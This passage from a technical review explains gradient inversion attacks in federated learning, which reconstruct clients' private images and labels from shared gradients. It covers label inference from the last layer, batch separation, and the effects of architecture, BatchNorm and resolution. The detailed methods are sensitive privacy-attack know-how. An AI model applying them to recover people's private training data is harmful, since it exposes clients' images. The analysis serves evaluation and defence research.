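If image $i$ changes by a small amount $d_i$, the average gradient changes by $J_i d_i / N$, where $J_i$ is that image's Jacobian. The effects of changes to different images can therefore cancel. When two images have nearly the same Jacobian, adding a small pattern to one and subtracting it from the other barely changes the gradient. The objective is then nearly flat in that direction, even if each image alone would be easy to recover.

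The average gradient also doesn't depend on the order of the images. Eight images have 8! = 40,320 orderings, and if the attacker searches for the labels as well, as in DLG, every ordering matches the gradient equally well. An attacker who knows the labels can assign one to each dummy image, and then only images with the same label can be swapped. This leaves 3! × 3! × 2! = 72 orderings for a batch with three images of one class, three of another and two of a third, and only one ordering if all eight labels differ.

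A batch of two one-pixel images shows the difference. Suppose the model has weight 1 and bias 0, so its output equals the pixel value, and the loss is half the squared difference between the output and a numerical label. An image $x$ with label $y$ then contributes $(x-y)x$ to the weight gradient and $x-y$ to the bias gradient.

Suppose the pixel 0.8 has label 0 and the pixel 0.2 has label 1. The client sends a weight gradient of (0.64 − 0.16)/2 = 0.24 and a bias gradient of 0. If the pixels were swapped but the labels were not, the weight gradient would be −0.06, and the squared distance from the target would be 0.09. Among valid pixel values, only 0.8 for label 0 and 0.2 for label 1 give a distance of zero.

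Now suppose both labels are 0. The client sends 0.34 and 0.5, and the two pixels reproduce this gradient exactly in either order. The gradient still determines the pixels, and the attacker doesn't need to know their order, but the search can stop between the two solutions. If both dummy pixels start at 0.5, the squared distance is 0.0081 and its derivative with respect to each pixel is −0.09. Every step changes them by the same amount, so they stay equal, and the search ends with both pixels at about 0.55 and a squared distance of about 0.004.

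This end point is a saddle. Any difference between the two pixels would grow, but slowly at first, because the derivative that separates them is proportional to the difference. Random starting images differ, so a real attack need not stay at the saddle, but it can spend many iterations near a blend of the images.

### Updating one image at a time

Zhu and colleagues found that DLG converged too slowly when it updated a whole batch together. They suspected that the $N!$ possible orderings of a batch of $N$ images made it hard for the solver to find an update direction. They instead updated only one image and its label in each iteration, working through the batch in turn.

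In the example with equal labels, updating the pixels in turn breaks the tie. Starting from 0.5 and 0.5 with a step size of 1, the first update moves the first pixel to 0.59. The derivative for the second pixel is then 0.004, so the next update makes that pixel slightly darker. Joint updates from the same start would never separate the two.

With this change, Zhu and colleagues report fast and stable convergence, although larger batches still took more iterations. The recovered images had more artefacts than those recovered from single-image batches, and sometimes came out in a different order. Updating the images in turn helps the search converge on one of the equivalent orderings but does not remove the others.

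### Reading labels from the last layer

An attacker can often work out the labels before the search begins. Most classifiers end in a fully connected layer followed by a softmax. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the derivative of the loss with respect to the fully connected layer's output for a class is $p - 1$ if the class is correct and $p$ otherwise, where $p$ is the network's predicted probability for that class. The derivative is therefore negative only for the correct class.

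The client sends the gradient of the last layer's weights rather than these derivatives. For each class, this gradient is the class's derivative multiplied by the features that enter the layer. Features are never negative after a ReLU or sigmoid, so the multiplication does not reverse the derivative's sign. Suppose the network gives three classes probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, the first class is correct, and the features are 0.4 and 1.2. The weight gradients are then (−0.32, −0.96), (0.20, 0.60) and (0.12, 0.36), and the negative entries identify the first class as the correct label.

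*iDLG* (Zhao, Mopuri and Bilen, 2020) compared this rule with DLG's joint search in 1,000 runs on untrained LeNets. The rule always found the label, while DLG ended with the wrong label in 10% of runs on MNIST, 17% on CIFAR-100 and 21% on LFW faces. DLG's errors came from its search, since the gradient contained the label every time.

A wrong label also prevents an accurate reconstruction. If the attacker fixes the wrong class, the dummy gradient for that class is negative where the target is positive, and no image can make the two match. Taking the label out of the search avoids this. Zhao and colleagues found that iDLG recovered accurate images more often than DLG on all three datasets. For the one face they show in detail, iDLG took 90 iterations to reach the quality that DLG reached in 200.

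#### Labels in a batch

Zhao and colleagues' iDLG rule needs a separate gradient for every image. In a batch, each image adds a large negative term to its own class and small positive terms to all the others. If the network gives each of 1,000 classes about the same probability, the other 63 images in a batch of 64 add only about 0.06 in total to a class whose own image contributes about −1, so the sum usually stays negative. GradInversion, the attack from *See through Gradients*, takes the most negative entry for each class and picks the $N$ classes with the lowest values. It assumes that no label occurs twice. On ImageNet validation batches of 64 without repeated labels, it found 98.21% of labels, while a batch version of the iDLG rule found 82.27%.

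The same methods did much worse in the tests in *AFGI* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which presents an attack with its own component for recovering repeated labels. The last column below is an estimate of the best possible score for a method that never repeats a label.

| Batch size | iDLG | GradInversion | AFGI's label block | Limit without repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.45% | 87.15% | 98.90% | 88% |
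| 8 | 58.11% | 75.29% | 87.01% | 79% |
| 32 | 48.85% | 68.85% | 80.96% | 76% |
| 64 | 46.07% | 66.48% | 79.24% | 76% |

The estimate is based on how Liu and colleagues chose their images. They picked each image from 1 to 100 places after the previous one, and ImageNet's validation set has 50 images per class. If the images were stored class by class, consecutive picks would share a label about a quarter of the time. At batch size 2, GradInversion comes within a percentage point of the limit these repeated labels would put on its accuracy, which suggests that they caused nearly all its errors. At batch size 64, they would account for most of its errors.

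AFGI's label block first lists the classes with negative gradients. It then passes the summed gradient of the last layer through the network's final layers and repeats any listed label whose score is well above the next one. At batch size 64, it scores only about three points above the limit for methods that cannot repeat a label, so it still makes many mistakes.

Another approach estimates how many images each class has. If all images had the same features, a class with two images would have about twice the gradient of a class with one. *High-Fidelity Gradient Inversion in Distributed Learning* (Ye, Luo and colleagues, AAAI 2024) approximates those common features with 40 pictures from the web. The method sorts each picture's features by size and keeps the 20 positions that vary least between pictures. An evolutionary search then finds the class counts that best explain the gradient, in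 under a second. The method recovered every label in the paper's example batch of 64 ImageNet images. It assumes that the server knows the batch size and that the network gives the correct classes low probabilities. The second assumption is most plausible early in training.

Ye and colleagues also show that label errors worsen the reconstructed images. For a batch with labels 0, 0, 1 and 1, GradInversion inferred 0, 1, 198 and 298, and its reconstructions had an LPIPS of 0.74. For a batch with four different labels, it inferred all four correctly, and the LPIPS was 0.41. Their own attack had an LPIPS of 0.27 on the first batch and 0.25 on the second.

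### Several images with the same label

Even with the right labels, images of the same class can be hard to separate. Guo and colleagues ran Geiping and colleagues' cosine attack on batches of four CIFAR-10 images, varying how many shared a label:

| Images with the same label | PSNR | SSIM | LPIPS | Cosine similarity of one image's gradient to the batch gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 22.03 dB | 0.741 | 0.056 | −0.03 |
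| 2 | 19.95 dB | 0.626 | 0.073 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 18.36 dB | 0.559 | 0.090 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 14.03 dB | 0.414 | 0.182 | 0.95 |

The loss of 8 dB means the squared error is more than six times as large. The batch size was the same throughout, so Guo and colleagues' square-root bound cannot explain the loss. They attribute it to the similarity of the gradients.

When all four images have the same label, each image's gradient has a cosine similarity of 0.95 to 0.97 with the batch gradient. Four copies of any one image would therefore produce a gradient within a cosine distance of about 0.05 of the target. The search has to recover all the differences between the four images from that small remaining distance.

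The gradient may still determine the images, since the true batch has a distance of zero and four copies do not. But separating the images reduces the distance so little that the search can stay near copies or blends for a long time, and the total variation penalty has more influence on the result.

Guo and colleagues show only one batch for each case, so the size of the drop is uncertain. A broader comparison also suggests a drop, since in large batches the attack did worse on CIFAR-10 than on CIFAR-100. The two datasets have the same resolution, but the CIFAR-100 images used all had different labels.

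### Agreement between seeds

GradInversion attacked batches of 8 to 48 ImageNet images at 224 × 224 pixels on a pretrained ResNet-50. After recovering the labels, it ran linked searches from eight seeds for 20,000 iterations. Searches from different seeds tend to produce the same object in slightly different positions, because a convolutional network responds similarly to an object wherever it appears. After 5,000 iterations, the attack therefore started aligning the images before averaging them.

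This step requires known, distinct labels so that the third image in one run corresponds to the third image in every other run. If two images had the same label, runs with different seeds could recover them in opposite orders, and averaging the runs would blend them.

*See through Gradients* reports these results for a batch of eight images as it adds each part of the objective. The mismatch is the Euclidean distance between gradients, summed over layers.

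| Objective | Gradient mismatch | PSNR | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise, before the search | 8.63 | 9.96 dB | 1.351 |
| Gradient matching only | 4.19 | 10.75 dB | 0.919 |
| with image priors | 3.21 | 12.06 dB | 0.655 |
| with agreement to a simple average | 2.92 | 12.26 dB | 0.578 |
| with agreement to an aligned average | 2.69 | 12.93 dB | 0.484 |

The extra terms improved the images and also reduced the gradient mismatch, so gradient matching alone had not found the best possible match. At least part of its poor result came from this failure of the search, not from several images having the same gradient.

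The best result relies on information that a server may not have. One of the priors compares the mean and variance of the activations in each batch normalisation layer with reference values, and the figures above take those values from the private batch, which only some distributed systems share. With the network's long-run averages instead, PSNR fell from 12.93 to 11.24 dB, slightly below the 11.70 dB of Geiping and colleagues' attack, though LPIPS was still better (0.633 against 0.749).

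At a batch size of 48, the attack recovered much less detail, but about 28% of the reconstructions were closer in network features to their own original than to any other image in the dataset. Some of the clients' images can therefore remain identifiable even when the average reconstruction quality over the batch is poor.

### Matching the deep layers first

Ye and colleagues' stepwise attack, which appeared in earlier comparisons as HFGradInv, first matches the gradients of the deepest layers and adds shallower layers later. It also leaves out a random 30% of the gradient entries at each step, which makes objects shift less without the need to run several seeds. The attack adds total variation after 3,000 of the 15,000 iterations and the batch normalisation prior after 5,000, so that the search can find the rough content before it smooths the image.

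With a pretrained ResNet-34 and batches of eight ImageNet images with different labels, the attack reached a PSNR of 15.12 dB and an LPIPS of 0.33, compared with 13.22 dB and 0.39 for GradInversion and 11.99 dB and 0.58 for Geiping and colleagues' attack. In a separate test of the components, adding the stepwise objective to the image priors raised PSNR from 10.79 to 14.71 dB, and delaying the priors raised it to 15.99 dB.

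Accuracy also depended on which of the ResNet's four blocks of layers supplied the gradient. Using only the deepest block gave an LPIPS of 0.36, and using the three deepest gave 0.27. Adding the shallowest block worsened it to 0.42, so Ye and colleagues left that block out of their other experiments. The extra entries made the search harder. They cannot have made the images less determined, because the full gradient contains everything that its parts contain.

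LPIPS rose gradually with batch size, and Ye and colleagues show recognisable images from a batch of 64. Zhu, Yang and colleagues found that the attack did much worse on batches of 16 and 32, but they used other datasets and different starting weights.

### Fully connected layers as mixtures of images

A fully connected layer offers another way to separate the images in a batch, because each neuron's gradient mixes the layer's inputs in different proportions. If the layer has at least as many neurons as there are images, the attacker may be able to undo the mixing, as one could separate voices at a party using several microphones.

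Kariyappa, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Cocktail Party Attack*, write this as $G = AX$. The rows of $X$ are the unknown images, $A$ contains the unknown mixing weights, and $G$ is the gradient. The attacker looks for an unmixing matrix $U$ such that $UG$ gives the images. For 64 Tiny-ImageNet images of 64 × 64 pixels, $U$ has 4,096 entries, while gradient matching has to find 786,432 pixel values. The size of $U$ does not depend on the resolution, and the attack needs no labels.

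The attack chooses $U$ by independent component analysis. A sum of many independent signals tends to have values that follow a bell curve, so the attack favours outputs whose values do not. It also penalises similar rows of $U$, which keeps it from recovering the same image twice, and adds a total variation penalty. In a test with 32 images, the penalty on similar rows mattered most. Removing it raised LPIPS from 0.081 to 0.546, while removing the bell-curve criterion raised it only to 0.092.

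On a two-layer fully connected network and 64 Tiny-ImageNet images, the attack reached an LPIPS of 0.217 (lower is better), against 0.620 for Geiping and colleagues' attack. On 256 CIFAR-10 images the two were almost equal, at 0.610 and 0.614, so reducing the size of the optimisation problem did not always make the reconstructions clearly better.

For a convolutional network, unmixing recovers only the features that enter the first fully connected layer. The attack then runs a second search for images with those features. On VGG-16 and ImageNet, this gave an LPIPS of 0.483 for 32 images and 0.509 for 1,024. Gradient matching gave 0.536 for 32 images and 0.652 for 256, and larger batches ran out of memory on eight GPUs. Combining the two methods worked best where memory allowed, with 0.469 for 256 images. Kariyappa and colleagues note that the second search becomes harder when the network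 compresses each image into fewer features.

#### Subspace constraints

Bouros and Liavas keep gradient matching but restrict its search space. Every input to a fully connected layer normally lies in the linear subspace spanned by the rows of that layer's weight gradient, if the layer has enough active neurons. Dividing each row by its neuron's bias gradient gives a tighter, affine constraint. If two images contribute 0.3 and 0.1 to a neuron's bias gradient, the division returns 75% of the first image plus 25% of the second. These shares always add to 100%, although some can be negative.

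The attack can impose the constraint strictly, by searching only within the subspace, or softly, by penalising images outside it. It also penalises features that leave the subspaces of later fully connected layers. These are the LPIPS scores for a three-layer network on Tiny-ImageNet:

| Activation | Batch size | Geiping and colleagues | Cocktail Party Attack | Soft affine constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
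| Leaky ReLU | 16 | 0.115 | 0.156 | 0.054 |
| Leaky ReLU | 128 | 0.406 | 0.274 | 0.092 |
| Leaky ReLU | 256 | 0.556 | 0.394 | 0.331 |
| ReLU | 16 | 0.469 | 0.156 | 0.186 |
| ReLU | 128 | 0.726 | 0.275 | 0.664 |
| ReLU | 256 | 0.739 | 0.387 | 0.685 |

With Leaky ReLU, the constraint helped at every batch size. With ReLU, at most ten neurons in the second layer were active, too few to estimate the subspace for these batches, and the Cocktail Party Attack did better.

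The constrained searches sometimes recovered one image twice and missed another. Giving them more dummy images than the batch contained often helped. For 16 CIFAR-10 images on the ReLU network, the soft affine attack's score improved from 0.161 to 0.034 when it searched for 32 images, but worsened to 0.236 when it searched for 12. Twice as many dummy images can still match the gradient, because recovering every image twice leaves the average gradient unchanged. The scores count only the best 16 reconstructions, so a real attacker would have to pick out the good ones by eye.

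Bouros and Liavas measured the cosine similarity between the recovered and true features on VGG-16. For batches of 256 with unknown labels, the strict linear constraint scored 0.614, compared with 0.919 for the Cocktail Party Attack. Supplying the labels raised the strict constraint's score to 0.957. The labels add very little information compared with the thousands of feature values per image, so most of the earlier error probably came from having to search for the labels and features together.

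## Network design, training state and image resolution

Even a single image with a known label is much harder to recover with some networks than with others. The network determines how each pixel contributes to the gradient, so its layers, training and input size all affect the search.

### Strides, padding and patches

The gradient of a convolution's kernels is a sum over positions,

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial K} = \sum_p \delta_p\, x_p^\top,$$

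where $x_p$ is the patch of the image at position $p$ and $\delta_p$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the layer's outputs there. The stride sets how many patches enter the sum. On a 32 × 32 image, raising it from 1 to 4 cuts the number from 1,024 to 64. If the kernels measure 4 × 4, those 64 patches still cover every pixel once. Early downsampling therefore doesn't have to discard anything, and it leaves fewer patches to separate. Max pooling is different, because it keeps only the largest value in each small window. The other values get a derivative of zero, so their patches drop out of the sum.

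How a network handles the image's border can determine whether the gradient contains an object's position. If a convolution wraps around at the edges, shifting the image shifts each layer's outputs, and the sum over positions stays the same. Geiping and colleagues recovered a good copy of the image from an ordinary network that pads the border with zeros, but from a wrap-around network they recovered an object in separate pieces. All shifted copies of the image match the wrap-around network's gradient, so more iterations would not restore the position.

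Vision transformers cut the image into patches, multiply each patch by the same weight matrix and add a learned vector, the position embedding, to each result. The gradient of a patch's position embedding is $\delta_p$. A client that trains these embeddings on a single image therefore sends every $\delta_p$ along with the sum above, which together give a system of linear equations for the patches. The system has one solution if the vectors $\delta_p$ are linearly independent. They can be in ViT-B/16, a common vision transformer, because it has 768 outputs per patch and only 196 patches in a 224 × 224 image.

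*How Does a Deep Learning Model Architecture Impact Its Privacy?* (2022) measured how much each part of ViT-B's gradient reveals. The attack reached 43.7 dB when it matched the whole gradient and 67.4 dB when it matched only the gradient of the stem (the patch weights and position embeddings), which holds less than 1% of the weights. The whole gradient includes the stem's, so the lower score came from the search, not from missing information.

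### How BatchNorm complicates the search

Batch normalisation, or BatchNorm, shifts and rescales the values in each channel of a layer using a mean and standard deviation. In training mode, it computes these from the current batch, over all images and positions. In inference mode, it uses fixed values stored during earlier training.

Suppose a channel holds the values 2, 4, 6 and 8. Their mean is 5 and their standard deviation is 2.24, so BatchNorm turns them into −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Then a change to one pixel raises the last value to 12. With the stored mean and standard deviation, only the last output changes, to 3.13. In training mode, the mean rises to 6 and the standard deviation to 3.74, so the outputs at all four positions change, to −1.07, −0.53, 0 and 1.60.

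The backward pass changes too. Let $\hat a_i$ be a normalised value, $e_i$ the derivative of the loss with respect to it, and $s$ the standard deviation. The derivative with respect to the value before normalisation is

$$\delta_i = \frac{e_i}{s} \ \text{(inference)}, \qquad \delta_i = \frac{1}{s}\bigl(e_i - \overline{e} - \hat a_i\,\overline{e\hat a}\bigr) \ \text{(training)},$$

where the bars denote averages over the channel. The attack has to differentiate this expression again with respect to the pixels. In inference mode $s$ is a constant. In training mode $s$, $\hat a_i$ and both averages depend on the image, and the same happens at every BatchNorm layer. Valadi and colleagues argue that this makes the problem worse conditioned.

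Training mode can also remove information. If a network's first convolution feeds only into BatchNorm, doubling every pixel doubles the standard deviation $s$ and leaves the normalised values unchanged. Each output gradient $\delta_p$ halves while each patch doubles, so the kernel's gradient stays the same. Adding a constant to every pixel also leaves it unchanged, because the $\delta_p$ sum to zero. Apart from small effects at the border and from the constant that prevents division by zero, the gradient is therefore the same at any brightness or contrast. Losing this information lowers the PSNR but would leave objects recognisable, so it does not explain reconstructions that are pure noise.

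Normalising the dummy image with the wrong statistics can worsen the reconstruction, since even the true image then produces the wrong gradient. Huang, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning*, noticed that Geiping and colleagues' code gives the attacker the mean and variance of the private batch, which clients need not share. When they used averages over the training data instead, reconstructions were poor. Computing the statistics from the dummy images worked better for a batch of 16 CIFAR-10 images, though some detail was missing, but a single ImageNet image remained unrecognisable. Hatamizadeh, Yin and colleagues (2022), in *Do Gradient Inversion Attacks Make Federated Learning Unsafe?*, also call the earlier attacks impractical when clients update their BatchNorm statistics during training, and propose a new attack for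 that case.

### Normalisation before or after the convolution

In the 2026 version of their study, Valadi and colleagues attacked two forms of ResNet-18 in training mode, with batches of 16 CIFAR-10 images. Both forms use residual blocks, in which a skip connection adds the block's input to its output. The original, post-activation form applies BatchNorm and ReLU after each convolution, except that the block's last ReLU comes after the addition. The pre-activation form applies BatchNorm and ReLU before each convolution and leaves the skip connection untouched.

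They report that the attack succeeds on the pre-activation network and fails on the post-activation one, although the best SSIM scores hardly differ, at only 0.054 and 0.041 respectively. A weaker version of the attack scored 0.040 on the pre-activation network, and they still count it as a success because the images kept recognisable content, so the finding rests on visual judgement.

When the clients computed their gradients in inference mode, images could also be reconstructed from the post-activation network's gradients. This comparison is more informative about BatchNorm because only the mode changes, not the architecture.

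Even with one image per gradient, attacks on object detectors recovered only faint structure from YOLOv8-nano in inference mode and failed against RetinaNet and DETR in both training and inference modes. RetinaNet normally trains with frozen BatchNorm statistics, so its result shows that fixed statistics are not enough to make an attack work.

### Two findings on depth

In a plain network, each extra layer multiplies the derivatives that reach earlier layers by another factor. A residual block computes $x + F(x)$, so its factor is $I + F'(x)$, and the identity $I$ passes part of the signal through unchanged. *Beyond Gradients* found that larger models were usually harder to invert and suggests that residual connections reduce the effect of size.

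Two groups tested ResNets of different depths and reached opposite conclusions:

| | Geiping and colleagues | Guo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | ResNet-18, 34 and 50 | ResNet-18 to ResNet-101 |
| Images | the first 10 in CIFAR-10's validation set | 64 from CIFAR-100, all with different labels |
| Images per gradient | 1 | 1 to 64 |
| Attack | cosine distance, total variation, Adam | the same |
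| Iterations | up to 24,000 | 24,000 |
| Initial step size | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Result | 22.0, 21.6 and 21.0 dB | ResNet-50 with one image was harder than ResNet-18 with 64 |

The attacks and their budgets are nearly identical, so a difference in effort doesn't explain the disagreement. Chance may explain part of it. Geiping and colleagues report that results on a given network typically varied by almost 6 dB. If each of their ten images had one run, the 1.1 dB gap between ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 has a standard error of about 2.6 dB, so their data would be compatible with a true loss of 5 dB.

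Guo and colleagues found a larger drop in reconstruction quality. On an untrained ResNet-18, they recovered single CIFAR-100 images at a PSNR of 21.4 dB and batches of 64 at 15.0 dB. If their comparison of architectures also used untrained networks and its ranking holds for PSNR, ResNet-50 reduced the attack's PSNR by more than 6 dB. They attribute the drop to a greater risk of local minima in complicated networks, but did not test this explanation.

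Neither experiment isolates depth. ResNet-50 uses a different kind of block from ResNet-18. ResNet-34 uses the same kind as ResNet-18, and it lost only 0.4 dB in Geiping and colleagues' test. ResNet-50 also has 53 BatchNorm layers, compared with 20 in ResNet-18, so any difference in how the two groups handled BatchNorm would affect it more. In *How Does a Deep Learning Model Architecture Impact Its Privacy?*, a trained ResNet-50 and a trained ResNet-101 gave similarly poor CIFAR-10 reconstructions, at 11.3 and 11.6 dB. Doubling the depth did not reduce accuracy further, though scores that low could not have fallen much.

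Images can also be recovered from the gradients of very deep networks. Geiping and colleagues obtained recognisable ImageNet pictures from a trained ResNet-152, but the results were very uneven. The reconstruction of a picture of two fish was clear, while that of a black swan showed almost nothing of the original.

### From ResNet-50 to ConvNeXt

ConvNeXt is a convolutional network that borrows many design choices from transformers. The same 2022 study turned a ResNet-50 into a ConvNeXt-T in 13 changes and attacked every version with 3,000 iterations on CIFAR-10. These are the starting point, the most informative changes and the end result:

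| Network after each change | PSNR | SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 10.6 dB | 0.09 |
| Stem with 4 × 4 patches | 13.0 dB | 0.17 |
| No activation or max pooling in the stem | 15.4 dB | 0.49 |
| GELU, a smoother function, in place of ReLU | 12.4 dB | 0.17 |
| Only one activation per block | 29.9 dB | 0.96 |
| Only one BatchNorm per block | 30.6 dB | 0.96 |
| LayerNorm in place of BatchNorm | 36.9 dB | 0.99 |
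| Complete ConvNeXt-T | 31.9 dB | 0.97 |

Classification accuracy stayed between 82 and 86% throughout, so the networks differ far more in what they leak than in how well they classify. The changes were added cumulatively, so a different order might change each one's share of the total.

Removing activations had by far the largest effect. In a separate test, the activation after the skip connection's addition mattered most. Pre-activation ResNets have no activation there, which may explain part of the difference between Valadi and colleagues' two ResNet-18s. It can't explain all of the difference, because the post-activation network became reconstructable in inference mode with that ReLU still in place.

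The switch to LayerNorm added 6 dB, but the same step gave every convolution a bias, which adds entries to the gradient. Valadi and colleagues suggest that normalisation hinders an attack when it depends on the current input. LayerNorm also depends on the current input, but in ConvNeXt it averages over the channels at one position, so it does not link distant parts of the image as BatchNorm does. That difference may matter more than whether the normalisation depends on the input.

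### Why trained networks are harder to attack

Besides shortening gradients, training makes the gradients of different images point in more similar directions. In the last layer, the gradient for one image is $(p - y)h^\top$, where $p$ holds the predicted probabilities, $y$ the correct label and $h$ the features. For two images, the cosine similarity of these gradients is

$$\cos(p_1 - y_1,\; p_2 - y_2)\,\cos(h_1, h_2).$$

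Training a classifier produces features that separate the classes but does little to preserve differences between two images of the same class. Suppose training raises the similarity of two such images' features from 0.6 to 0.95, while their errors have a similarity of 0.9. The similarity of their gradients then rises from 0.54 (0.6 × 0.9) to about 0.86 (0.95 × 0.9), so the search has a smaller difference between the gradients to tell the images apart.

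Guo and colleagues plotted the gradients of CIFAR-100 images and found them more alike in a trained network than in an untrained one. Their attack also did worse on trained ResNet-18s than on untrained ones. They give a proof that more similar gradients make recovery harder, but it treats every image whose gradient is close to the target gradient as a separate local minimum. The result is plausible, but the proof does not establish it, because many of those images could be slight variations around a single minimum.

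*SoK* (2024), a review of gradient leakage with its own experiments, trained nine networks on CIFAR-10 for 100 rounds and attacked them in each round. The networks were most vulnerable in the early rounds. For VGG-11, the PSNR of the reconstructions stayed below 10 dB after about 15 rounds. Reconstruction tended to fail once the gradient became very sensitive to small changes in the image, which agrees with Hong and colleagues' finding that high curvature goes with larger errors. Smaller gradients alone would reduce this sensitivity, so something else must also change during training.

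Training affects what an attacker recovers as well as how accurately. Geiping and colleagues found that reconstructions from trained networks drifted towards typical features of the class, such as bluer feathers on a bird. Objects also moved or appeared twice, which they attributed to data augmentation (training on shifted and altered copies of images). In experiments on ImageNet, *SoK* reports reconstructions that showed the outline of a clock but not the correct time, and backgrounds but not the numbers or text in front of them.

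### Image resolution

A 224 × 224 image has 49 times as many pixels as a 32 × 32 one, but the convolutional layers have the same number of weights in both cases. Each kernel's gradient therefore has the same number of entries but sums over 49 times as many positions.

*SoK* proves that different inputs can produce the same gradient if the gradient has fewer entries than the batch has pixel values. The count guarantees this only for some inputs. This limit is far from being reached here, since a ResNet-18's gradient has enough entries for more than 70 images at 224 × 224. In tests on ResNet-18 at resolutions from 32 × 32 to 512 × 512, *SoK* found good reconstructions only below 64 × 64 and for batches of fewer than 30.

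Guo and colleagues report these PSNRs for an untrained ResNet-18:

| Images | 1 per gradient | 32 per gradient | 64 per gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 32 × 32 | 22.0 dB | 12.6 dB | 12.5 dB |
| CIFAR-100, 32 × 32 | 21.4 dB | 16.7 dB | 15.0 dB |
| ImageNet, 224 × 224 | 15.8 dB | 12.3 dB | 12.2 dB |

The first CIFAR-10 figure may be a misprint, since the paper gives identical PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS values for a batch of four images with different labels. The ImageNet row also differs from the others in content and in its total variation weight, which was 10,000 times smaller.

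Guo and colleagues resized ImageNet pictures to separate the effect of resolution from that of content. Doubling the height and width harmed the attack more than doubling the batch size did, and they conclude that resolution matters more. But the first change quadruples the number of pixels, while the second only doubles it, so the comparison does not show that adding pixels by enlarging images does more harm than adding the same number through extra images.

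### Modern networks at full resolution

Valadi and colleagues also attacked five networks in their standard ImageNet form, at 224 × 224 pixels. They gave the attacker favourable conditions, with one image per gradient, a known label and no dropout. They drew five images at random and kept the one they could reconstruct best from Swin-T, a transformer that had been the most vulnerable in preliminary tests. They then tried to reconstruct that image from every network, running 30 attacks from different starting images and tuning the settings for each network.

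| Network | Images per gradient | SSIM | Recovered content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-T | 1 | 0.387 | coarse structure and colours |
| ConvNeXt-T | 1 | 0.343 | traces of colour |
| SwinV2-T | 1 | 0.338 | traces of colour |
| MaxViT-T | 1 | 0.214 | almost only noise |
| ViT-B/16 | 1 | 0.017 | almost only noise |
| Swin-T | 2 | 0.108 | almost only noise |

Only Swin-T gave a partly recognisable picture, and it was no longer recognisable when a second image was added. Valadi and colleagues attribute this to the number of possible combinations of inputs. A shortage of gradient entries is not the reason, since Swin-T has more than 27 million weights, each with its own gradient entry, and two images have only about 300,000 pixel values. If the two images had different labels, the known labels would also have fixed their order.

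SwinV2-T leaks less than its predecessor, Swin-T, and applies normalisation after each block's main operation instead of before it. The drop in leakage resembles the difference between the two ResNet-18s, but SwinV2-T also changes how attention works, so normalisation may not be the cause.

When Valadi and colleagues adapted the networks to CIFAR-10, with less downsampling in the stem, they reconstructed images accurately from both Swin-T and SwinV2-T, but still not from ViT-B/16, MaxViT-T or ConvNeXt-T. Image resolution and the stem changed together, so this does not show which change made SwinV2-T vulnerable.

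ConvNeXt-T and ViT-B/16 resisted attack on CIFAR-10, but the 2022 study recovered images from ConvNeXt-T at 31.9 dB and from ViT-B at 43.7 dB. The ConvNeXt stem in the 2022 study used 4 × 4 patches with a stride of 4, while Valadi and colleagues used 3 × 3 kernels with a stride of 1, which gives 16 times as many patches to separate. Nobody has tested whether the difference in stems explains the contradictory results.

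For ViT-B/16, the gradient determines the image exactly if the client sends the gradient of the position embeddings and the derivatives at the 196 patches are linearly independent, even though gradient matching did not find the image. This casts doubt on Valadi and colleagues' conclusion that the gradients of this model lack usable information. They based that conclusion on their failed attacks and on tests that start from a corrupted copy of the true image.

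Valadi and colleagues acknowledge most of the study's other limits. Each setting has a single target, and the ImageNet picture was chosen using Swin-T, which may have exaggerated that network's lead over the others. Success depends partly on visual judgement, because SSIM also rises when colours match, as the small gap between Swin-T and ConvNeXt-T shows. The attacks also use no learned image priors. Valadi and colleagues point out that GradViT, an attack guided by a pretrained convolutional network, has reconstructed 224 × 224 images from the gradients of vision transformers, so their results do not extend to attackers who use such priors.

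## Telling a failed search from missing information

A gradient usually has far more entries than the image has pixels, but it may still not determine the image, because many entries can repeat the same information. Wang, Lee and Lei give an extreme example in *Reconstructing Training Data from Model Gradient, Provably*. Take a two-layer network with no activation function, whose output is $a^\top W x$, and let $r_i$ be the error on image $i$ (the output minus the label). Up to a constant, a batch of images then produces a gradient of $Ws$ for the weights $a$ and $as^\top$ for the weights $W$, where

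$$s = \sum_i r_i x_i .$$

With 1,000 hidden units and two 32 × 32 colour images, the client sends about three million numbers, and the attacker needs to recover only 6,144 pixel values. But these numbers depend on the images only through $s$, which has 3,072 entries. Infinitely many pairs of images give the same $s$, so no search could identify the right pair.

### Rank analysis

Zhu and Blaschko count equations layer by layer. Their closed-form method works backwards from the network's output, so when it reaches a layer, the attacker already has that layer's outputs and the derivatives of the loss with respect to them. Each output and each weight's gradient then gives one linear equation for the layer's inputs.

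Suppose an image has four pixels, and a kernel with weights 1 and 2 covers the first two pixels and then the last two. Suppose also that the derivative of the loss with respect to each output is 1. Two different images then give identical results:

| Image | Outputs | Kernel gradient |
|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.1) | 1.0 and 0.8 | 0.8 and 0.5 |
| (0.4, 0.3, 0.4, 0.2) | 1.0 and 0.8 | 0.8 and 0.5 |

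There are four equations for four pixels, but one is redundant because the sum of each weight times its gradient must equal the sum of each output times its derivative. Both are 1.8 here. A million extra weights in later layers would not help, because those layers receive the same outputs from both images. A second kernel in this layer, such as one with weights 1 and −1, would distinguish the images. Its outputs are −0.2 and 0.5 for the first image and 0.1 and 0.2 for the second.

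Zhu and Blaschko summarise the count for each layer in a rank analysis index:

$$\text{index} = |x| - |W| - |z| - |V|.$$

Here $|x|$ is the number of input values, $|W|$ the number of weights, $|z|$ the number of outputs and $|V|$ the number of relations that earlier layers impose on the inputs. For example, if an earlier layer turns two values $p$ and $q$ into $p$, $q$ and $p+q$, the third value must equal the sum of the first two, which adds one equation. A positive index means there are too few equations for complete recovery, while a negative index means complete recovery is possible if the equations are independent. The layer with the highest index sets the limit for the whole network.

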